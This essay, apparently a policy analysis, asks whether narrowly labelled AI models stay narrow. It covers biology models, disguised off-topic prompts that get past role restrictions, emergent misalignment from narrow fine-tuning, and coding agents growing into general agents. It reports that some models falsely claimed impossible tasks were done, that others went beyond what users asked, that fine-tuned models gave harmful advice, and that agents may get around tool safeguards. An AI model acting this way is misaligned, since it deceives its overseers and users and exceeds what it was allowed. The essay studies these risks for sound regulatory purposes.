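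Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 percent of frontier language models, which it included because they can also assist with biology, and for 1.4 percent of the other models. The 1.4 percent covers obscure biology models as well as notable ones, since the totals imply that 17 of 1,174 had safeguards, compared with 21 of 22 frontier language models. Epoch AI's summary could be misread as limiting both figures to notable models.

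The rate for notable biology models seems to be higher. Epoch AI reports safeguards for 35 percent of the 72 notable models, or about 25. If all 22 language models are among the 72, then about 4 of the other 50 had safeguards, or 8 percent. That is still far below the language models' 95 percent, but the comparison is fairer because both groups consist of well-known models.

A safeguard had to be something the developers did, such as filtering the model's outputs, restricting access or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. A remark that the benefits outweighed the risks didn't count. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked. For the less prominent models, nobody rechecked the entries where the software found no safeguard, so it may have missed some. Developers may also have taken precautions that they didn't mention in their papers. Either omission would make the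 1.4 percent figure too low.

A more serious difficulty is that the models differ widely in what they could do. Almost half of those in the census are tools for designing proteins and small molecules, many of them for ordinary drug research, and it would be strange to demand a safeguard on every one. The census doesn't rank models by danger, so it can't show how many of the dangerous ones lack safeguards.

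Yassif, Teran and Palmer agree in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that biology models have almost no equivalent of the safeguards at the large AI companies. They describe an early screening method, developed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, that checks what a user is asking a protein-design tool to target before the tool designs anything. They have an interest in promoting the method, and it covers only one kind of tool so far, but it suggests that technical impossibility doesn't fully explain the lack of safeguards. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their science products, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science, to trusted users, so in those cases specialisation in biology has gone with tighter control.

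### Reasons to treat biology models more gently

New rules would apply mostly to people outside large companies. Universities produced the great majority of the models in Epoch AI's census, and a university laboratory rarely has a safety team or a lawyer who knows the AI Act. Hopkins notes that the Act already exempts models developed solely for scientific research, though a commercial model such as ESM3 does not qualify. Companies are far more prominent among the notable models, so duties limited to the most capable models might spare most academics.

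Openness also has medical benefits. EvolutionaryScale points to work by BioNTech and InstaDeep, which adapted an earlier ESM model to study the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other teams have used ESM models to improve antibodies. Epoch AI found that developers had built 58 of the models in its census on ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. They could hardly have done so if its makers had kept it private.

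The makers of both models also left some data out of training, though no law required it. Epoch AI reports that the open version of ESM3 and Evo 2 both excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and that the model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. Later work raises doubts about how durable this kind of data removal is. Still, the developers gave up some scientific usefulness by excluding the data, and Evo 2 is one of the few biology models whose makers also reported a risk assessment before release.

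Perhaps the strongest reason for calm is that a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material and gets it to work in a laboratory, which takes skill, money and time. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what customers request. Qureshi and colleagues mention researchers who, for reasons like these, think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

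Qureshi and colleagues answer with a chain of seven steps between forming an intention and carrying out an attack. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If an attacker must succeed at every step, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

Doubling the chance of success at four steps would multiply the overall chance by 2⁴, or 16, even though no single step had become easy. But if the chance at one of the other steps is close to zero, as sceptics could argue, the overall chance would still be close to zero after that increase. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they have no measurements to support them. Their chain shows how modest help at several steps could greatly raise the overall chance, but it doesn't establish how much ESM3 raises it.

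### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In an experiment published in Science on 6 August 2026, a team led by Samuel King and Brian Hie at Stanford used Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria and are considered harmless to people. They started from a well-known phage that attacks E. coli. Its genome has fewer than 6,000 base pairs, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome.

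The model generated thousands of genomes. According to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the team built and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 successful phages. A few were fitter than the natural phage. A mixture of the 16 quickly overcame resistance in bacteria that it could no longer kill, so the researchers hope such mixtures might one day replace antibiotics that have stopped working.

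In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who researches phage treatments at Waikato University, noted that only about 5 percent of the designs worked. He added that half of the successful phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution had probably helped improve them. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models because researchers had to test each genome in the laboratory.

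Both points support the argument about laboratory skill. But a success rate of one in twenty is less reassuring if a competent team can test 300 designs, and García Ojalvo expects later versions to be more efficient, though perhaps not dramatically so. The phage's tiny, thoroughly studied genome also made it about the easiest case the team could have picked. According to Gavi's article, the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. It does show that a model restricted to DNA can produce a complete working virus, which is a significant capability for a system that the AI Act may treat as too narrow to present systemic risk.

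Hie defends the decision to let anyone download Evo 2. He told Stanford University that existing pathogens are a greater danger than possible AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that tools like his would strengthen defences against both natural pandemics and deliberate attacks. This is a good answer to the worry that Evo 2 gives attackers something they lack today, but it doesn't address Hopkins' worry that future models might design something worse than anything found in nature.

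### When a general agent operates a specialised tool

Much of the reassurance so far assumes that a user needs considerable expertise to run a biology model. The user has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs and understand results that aren't in any human language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) that AI agents may remove much of this difficulty. The brief describes general agents that help to select tools, translate their inputs and outputs, and combine several tools in one piece of work.

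The Forum thinks this could make existing abilities available to more people and let experts attempt things that were impractical before. Evaluators may miss some of the combined risk if they test each technology by itself. A tester might clear a language model because it can't design proteins and a protein model because it can't plan a project, although the two together could do both.

The Forum calls its findings preliminary and bases them largely on conversations with experts, so the brief is weak evidence about the size of the risk. However, the brief cites tests by the research organisation RAND in which agents could already carry out the first stages of choosing and operating biological tools. It also cites work suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or get around them.

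This makes the dispute over protein "language" seem largely irrelevant. A biology model doesn't need to process English if an agent can convert a user's instructions into inputs for it. Together, the two models are in practice a general-purpose system with expert biological abilities, but the law still classifies them separately.

Regulators still have one way to scrutinize biological tools under this arrangement. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must already evaluate it, and the Commission could expect those evaluations to include the biological tools that agents are likely to use. The Forum itself recommends testing agents and tools together, and says that developers can monitor how their own agents use such tools, but not the wider supply of biology models. But if someone runs a downloadable agent and a downloadable biology model on their own computers, no company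 monitors that use.

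## Experiments on whether a restricted system stays restricted

Unlike protein and DNA models, most products with a narrow label start as a general language model that a developer then restricts. The developer can instruct the model to stick to one job, train it further on that job, or remove the abilities it doesn't need (or never teach them). The European Commission exempts models that are competent only at narrow tasks but hasn't said how to test for this. Researchers have tested all three ways of restricting a model, mostly for other reasons, and some restrictions hold up far better than others.

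### Instructions to do one job

The furniture shop's help bot relies on its system prompt to keep it to questions about orders. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such prompts work by writing them for 21 assistants with one job each, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the role, the questions to answer and to refuse, a standard reply for refusals, and rules for resisting manipulation, and included examples. Many real products probably have less careful instructions.

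The researchers then asked each assistant 3,351 factual questions from a general-knowledge test, none of them related to its job. They asked each question once as written and once after a language model had rewritten it to look like a normal request for that assistant. For the scheduling assistant, a chemistry question might be rewritten to come from a patient who needs the answer before booking. A model used to check the rewrites judged nearly 99 percent of them equivalent to the original questions. Each assistant also received 50 legitimate questions per language, to check that it wasn't refusing everything.

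The overall score combines the two aims:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the percentage of legitimate questions the assistant accepts and *R* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. This kind of average stays low if either number is low. Llama-3.3 accepted 99.6 percent of legitimate questions, but it refused only 69.7 percent of the plain off-topic ones and 4.2 percent of the disguised ones. That makes *R* about 37 and the score 53.9.

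The table gives English results for the larger model from each open-weight family (models anyone can download) and for three leading closed models.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
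| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Smaller models usually did worse. The open families' scores, each averaged over a larger and a smaller model, were about 71 for Qwen, 68 for GPT-OSS, 65 for Mistral, 59 for Phi, 52 for Gemma and 39 for Llama. Refusals also varied by language, with Qwen-3 235B refusing 29 percent of the disguised questions in English but 62 percent in Hindi. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Across seven sizes of Qwen tested with and without it, reasoning lowered the average English score from about 55 to 44, although one size's score rose from 65 to 89.

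Lei and colleagues' conclusion that "all evaluated models remain highly operationally unsafe" fits the open-weight models but not Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored above 97 in the same study. However, the researchers report that a further, undisclosed rewrite got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their role.

Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against a persistent user. Suppose an assistant answers 5 percent of disguised questions and a user tries 20 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. In practice they may not be independent, because one success can make the next easier. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 percent of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3 percent after it had answered one.

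Lei and colleagues tried two simple fixes that add text after the user's question. The first tells the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before responding. It raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95 and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65 to 92. The second asks the model to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, which removes some of the disguise. It raised Llama-3.3's score by 23 points and GPT-5's from 89 to 92.

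Neither fix works everywhere. With the reminder about the system prompt, Gemma-3 27B refused far more off-topic questions but accepted only 37 percent of legitimate ones, so its score fell from 64 to 51. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model, also lost points because it refused too many legitimate questions. A company would have to test a fix on its own product and in every language it supports.

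Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. Newer models may well follow their instructions better, as the 2025 gap between the leading closed models and the rest suggests, but a vendor can't cite these scores as evidence for a model the researchers never tested.

Most of the forbidden answers in this experiment were harmless, and it matters little if a shop's bot explains photosynthesis. The stakes are higher in medicine. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about the software's configuration or documentation. If a user asks for a diagnosis, an answer could breach regulatory boundaries even if it is medically correct. Under the framework, developers should therefore test explicitly for out-of-scope advice. This seems right to me, because a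 statement of intended purpose is much more believable when it is backed by a measured refusal rate.

Instructions in a system prompt restrict only the product, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A good refusal rate is useful evidence about how a hiring or medical product behaves in normal use, but it is almost no evidence of whether the underlying model could help with a weapon.

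### Further training on one task

Fine-tuning has sometimes had much wider effects than the developer would have guessed, though it might be expected to produce a more lasting restriction because it changes the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

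The original researchers used two controls. In one, they trained models on secure code written for the same requests. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code alone was enough to cause it. The researchers suggested that the assistant's apparent intention mattered, because a helpful assistant has no innocent reason to add flaws nobody asked for. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

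Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect wasn't limited to code. They wrote questions in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and generated correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any of the fields, but not after training on the correct ones. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to find in a training set.

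#### How large the effect is

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice got no points merely for giving more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

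Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. If a model deceived users in 20 percent of answers before and 60 percent after, Δ would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. It had moved half of the way to the worst possible result.

Averaged over the behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079 and Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Model size didn't explain the differences. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on general ability tests, so part of its result may reflect a damaged model rather than a malicious one. Qwen's result may reflect the fine-tuning method, a light form that trains small add-on components. In this model's unusual architecture, those components bypassed a large part of the network.

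Training on insecure code caused the original effect but had little effect here. After this training, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley's team had used. The broader tests still showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a short list of questions can miss a real change. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

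#### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to a "misaligned persona". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they associate with toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned without the fine-tuning, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. On this account, the model learned how villains talk from its original training text, and the bad examples made it more likely to act like one.

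In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found support for this in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Others think the persona explanation makes the effect sound stranger than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question lay to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged questions in small groups, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would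 be for single questions. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow training from its internal activity beforehand.

Li and colleagues also found that the same content caused roughly half as much misalignment when presented as code rather than as advice. They tried to cancel misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing an internal direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code, but this made the medical model worse. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all such models share a single evil persona, though it doesn't refute the steering experiments. Personas may describe what changes inside some models, while distance from the training data predicts where the change will appear. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved.

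#### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the standard test questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 25 percent when the researchers told the model to format its answers as a Python string. With the same instruction, 43 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes without fish.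 The model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data reduced the problem. After 10,000 good examples, a GPT-4o model that had first learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time with the Python format, and close to zero without it. The control data about teaching security was less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question came with a similar classroom explanation, although GPT-4o models almost never did.

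This matters for specialised products because their customers routinely supply the relevant context. Someone using a coding assistant, for example, will nearly always mention code. If a developer tests the assistant's general behaviour only with casual questions, those may be the conditions where a fault is least likely to appear.

#### What this means for specialised models

The misalignment came from bad training examples. Controls trained on correct advice or secure code stayed close to normal. Domingues and colleagues had matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and these also showed almost no change. The experiments therefore don't show that every specialised model is unsafe, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on accurate clinical notes has no reason to expect similar misalignment. But they do show that a developer can't assume a model will behave well outside a task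 just because it was trained only on that task.

They also cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning makes a model narrow. In the same benchmark, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original average on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, though their answers became less coherent. Heavier training on one subject might reduce a model's other abilities further, but until someone measures that, it makes sense to keep treating a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues do.

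### Removing abilities or never teaching them

A developer who wants a truly narrow model could train it from scratch on one task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case in which this fails. They gave small neural networks the task of determining whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones (its parity). Each of four easy tasks used a different set of four digits, and a hard task used all sixteen.

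Of 40 networks trained on both the easy tasks and the hard one, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone. The likely reason is that a network can solve the four easy tasks first and then combine their answers, which is far easier than handling sixteen digits at once. If important real skills are built this way, a developer may have to train a broad model to get a strong narrow one.

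The researchers call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of text. Chess engines and protein models also work well without broad training. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can fail, not that it usually does. It may help explain why the best coding models can also answer questions about unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

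#### Cutting skills out of a general model

Another approach is to train a broad model and then prune it, deleting the parts that the chosen task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity puzzles and pruned them to keep only one. They could often recover some of the unwanted skill with a little retraining, because the two skills shared parts of the network. How much the skills overlapped depended on the random starting point of training.

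A better method was to keep training the network on the wanted skill while penalising unnecessary connections. In the example the researchers examined, a very small network, they could then remove many more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not bring the unwanted one back.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python. Pruning and then retraining it took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so we don't know whether the models became narrower as well as smaller.

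#### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence that a developer can limit a language model comes from filtering its training data, much as Evo 2's developers left out some viruses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise remain normal.

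The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", which discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which could keep harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology that offered no list of answers to compare, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few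 hundred steps.

That is an impressive improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker wouldn't need a data centre to go further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the collection they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. A government or a well-funded group could afford that. The experiment also used harmless test questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and its models were much weaker than leading ones.

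A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if someone supplied it. Circuit breaking, a separate technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, blocked this. No combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model that can search the web may therefore regain some of what its developers left out, although the user could often have found the same page without the model.

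A follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that filtering could work better in larger models. It tested filtering on medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that if a biography contained a medical sentence, the model could still learn from the rest of it. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

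The factor grew with model size, which is good news if the trend continues. Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones, which answers a worry that a model must understand a subject to know when to decline. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so their work does not show how a frontier model would respond to filtering.

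Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has not reliably made models resist producing it. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents. By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to filter out the ability to rank job applicants, because it requires little more than ordinary reading and judgement. Data filtering is therefore more promising for preventing catastrophic misuse than for keeping a general assistant out of hiring.

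It also doesn't make a model narrow in the usual sense. A language model that knows no virology but can write essays, translate and program is still general-purpose. Its developer could reasonably claim that one danger is lower, which is often the more useful claim, but would need different evidence to claim that it can do only one job.

| Method | What it limits | How well it held | What a developer would have to show before calling the product narrow |
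|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Which requests the product answers | The larger models refused between 4 and 99 percent of disguised off-topic questions | High refusal rates for plain, disguised and repeated attempts, and that users can't remove the instructions; this supports a claim about the product, not the model |
| Further training on one task | Mainly the model's habits and strengths | Six of eight models kept nearly all their general ability, and bad examples could affect unrelated subjects | Poor performance outside the task, and safe behaviour there with and without the product's usual context |
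| Pruning | The size of the model and, sometimes, its other skills | Unwanted skills often returned in toy networks unless researchers added a penalty during training | That skills outside the task are gone and do not come back with modest retraining |
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a chosen subject | It resisted 10,000 steps of retraining but failed when the user supplied the information | That the missing knowledge stays missing after retraining and with web access, and that the model is also incompetent at other tasks |

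## How deployed products outgrow their stated purpose

A restricted model can do more than its intended job in an experiment, and some products on the market have done the same. Coding assistants are the best-documented case. In five years they went from suggesting short pieces of code to running commands, browsing the web and preparing budgets. Their developers published dated launch posts and safety documents, so readers can check how far testing kept up with these new uses.

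### Codex from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI made the first Codex by training a language model further on public code. A programmer described a small function in English and the model wrote it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, put the model's ability at about the level of easy job-interview problems. Each extra operation in the description cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two or three. A version of the model powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested code while a programmer typed.

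The researchers published a hazard analysis of Codex even though the model was modest. They concluded that it did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", though they expected stronger models to change that. They worried more about programmers accepting code that looked correct but wasn't, and recommended that a qualified person review the output before running it. They also compared the product to autocomplete, because the user decided what to keep.

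In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for an agent that could edit files, run commands and test its own work. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the model behind the cloud version as "purpose-built for software development". OpenAI did not intend the model for general chat, but ran its standard tests for harmful conversation anyway because the model was capable of it. Three months later, xAI cited a coding model's purpose to play down its bad honesty score.

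OpenAI also tested for dangers specific to the product. The model refused 97 percent of a large set of malware tasks and ignored 98 percent of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent will read. Early versions often reported that they had finished impossible tasks. They reported failure in only 15 percent of the test cases, and further training raised that to 85 percent.

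Much of the case for safety rested on confining each agent to a sealed container on OpenAI's servers, without access to the internet or the user's computer. OpenAI said that an agent with network access might accidentally destroy data in a remote database, and that one running on a user's machine might delete local files.

Four months later, OpenAI had loosened those limits. *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes a new Codex model that also ran on users' own computers and let them configure network access, which everyone had previously had to accept as restricted. OpenAI later explained that users had said they understood the risks and wanted the choice. Network access stayed off by default, and a local agent could edit only the current project unless the user allowed more.

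In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below its "High" level. Its successor in December, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), also fell short. OpenAI changed the classification in February 2026, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High.

The February release also changed what Codex was for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) advertised an agent that could do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". On OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, the model scored 64.7 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the previous Codex model and about 72 percent for people. It also matched the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office work across 44 occupations. The "coding-focused" label in the same day's system card may have fairly described the model's training,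 but it was a poor guide to how customers would use it.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could now operate the apps on a Mac with its own cursor, generate images, remember a user's preferences and schedule its own future work over days or weeks. OpenAI also added more than 90 plugins. In May, Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) reported support for uses that comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

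OpenAI's April post did not mention safety testing, though the company may have tested computer use when it assessed the underlying models. OpenAI's system cards generally accompany new models, but Codex gained considerable powers through a feature update. A customer who wanted to know how safely Codex handled a desktop full of private files would have had to look in a document that wasn't about the update.

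The next model release narrowed that gap. On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent built on Codex technology that prepares spreadsheets, slides and reports, and began merging the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026)). The same day, OpenAI published a long safety report on the model behind it. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers whether the model overwrites users' data, whether it asks before taking risky actions on a computer, and whether instructions hidden in connected apps can hijack it. The flagship version, Sol, scored 1.000 on known attacks through connected apps. On a harder set involving search and other tools, it scored 0.910, compared with 0.697 for GPT-5.4.

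OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tests, though it still did so rarely. This matters more for an agent with access to someone's email than for one in a sealed container. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* attributed the delay to national security fears.

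By November, the same models were serving Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*. OpenAI had by then repeatedly retested its models and raised their risk classification as they improved. It doesn't mention in its launch posts whether it also reconsidered Codex's legal category. That question became more pressing once people used Codex outside programming.

### Claude Code and Cowork

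Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a computer's terminal, in early 2025. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says that the company expected developers to use it for coding, but that they "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Anthropic also saw its own marketing and data teams choose Claude Code over its ordinary chat product.

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, recalls having described Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. It could help with any task that someone can do by running code or typing commands, which covers almost anything on a computer. On this account, Anthropic could turn a programmer's tool into an office assistant without adding much ability, mainly by giving it a less intimidating interface.

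Cowork was that interface. Anthropic built it on "the very same foundations" as Claude Code and launched it on 12 January 2026 for subscribers to its most expensive individual plans. Business customers got it within two weeks. It reached phones and the web in July (Hale, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*, 2026). Anthropic merged it with ordinary chat for individual subscribers in September (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*) and for large organisations in October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). In under two years, a way of working designed for programmers had become part of Anthropic's general assistant.

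When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could try to redirect it through web content. It added that these risks "aren't new with Cowork". That is true of the software, but the risks may be new to many of the people using it. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code and can read a command before approving it, while someone who asks Cowork to tidy a folder of family photographs may have no backup. Anthropic acknowledged that many users would be trying such a tool for the first time, and advised precautions.

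The launch post contains warnings but no test results. As with Codex, the lack of results is weak evidence about what testing took place, because Anthropic also publishes its main safety results by model. In later support pages, Anthropic tells users that the permission checks on Cowork's other tools don't apply when Claude controls the screen directly, and strongly advises against using its browser for sensitive information.

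Anthropic also told organisations that need audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads", according to Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a notice to staff. Anthropic's logging tools did not record what Cowork did, so a university could not have investigated an incident properly. By September 2026 one of those tools covered Cowork but the audit log still didn't, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells related services. This advice is more useful than a general statement of purpose because it identifies a specific missing safeguard, but it works only if customers read it and can tell which of their work is regulated.

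### Health chatbots and their stated purpose

In the United States, the stated purpose of health software can determine whether it needs any review before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Two kinds of product can largely avoid this regulation.

A general wellness product encourages healthy living and poses little risk. A sleep app that reminds people to keep regular bedtimes can qualify, but one that its maker advertises as detecting sleep apnoea generally can't. The other category is clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals. A 2016 law exempts some of this software if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't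 cover software that advises patients.

The FDA revised its guidance on both categories on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) recount in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They note that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment before making the changes. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies watch it closely because it describes how the FDA reads the law (Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026)).

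The maker's own words remain central to whether the FDA oversees a product. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises wellness companies to check that their claims and marketing don't refer to specific diseases. But JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that a product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight, for example if they suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use.

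Classifying a product by its stated purpose works for a step counter, which does the same few things for everyone. A chatbot is harder to classify because its users choose the subject. Even if its maker never mentions disease in the advertising, someone will still type in a list of symptoms and ask what is wrong.

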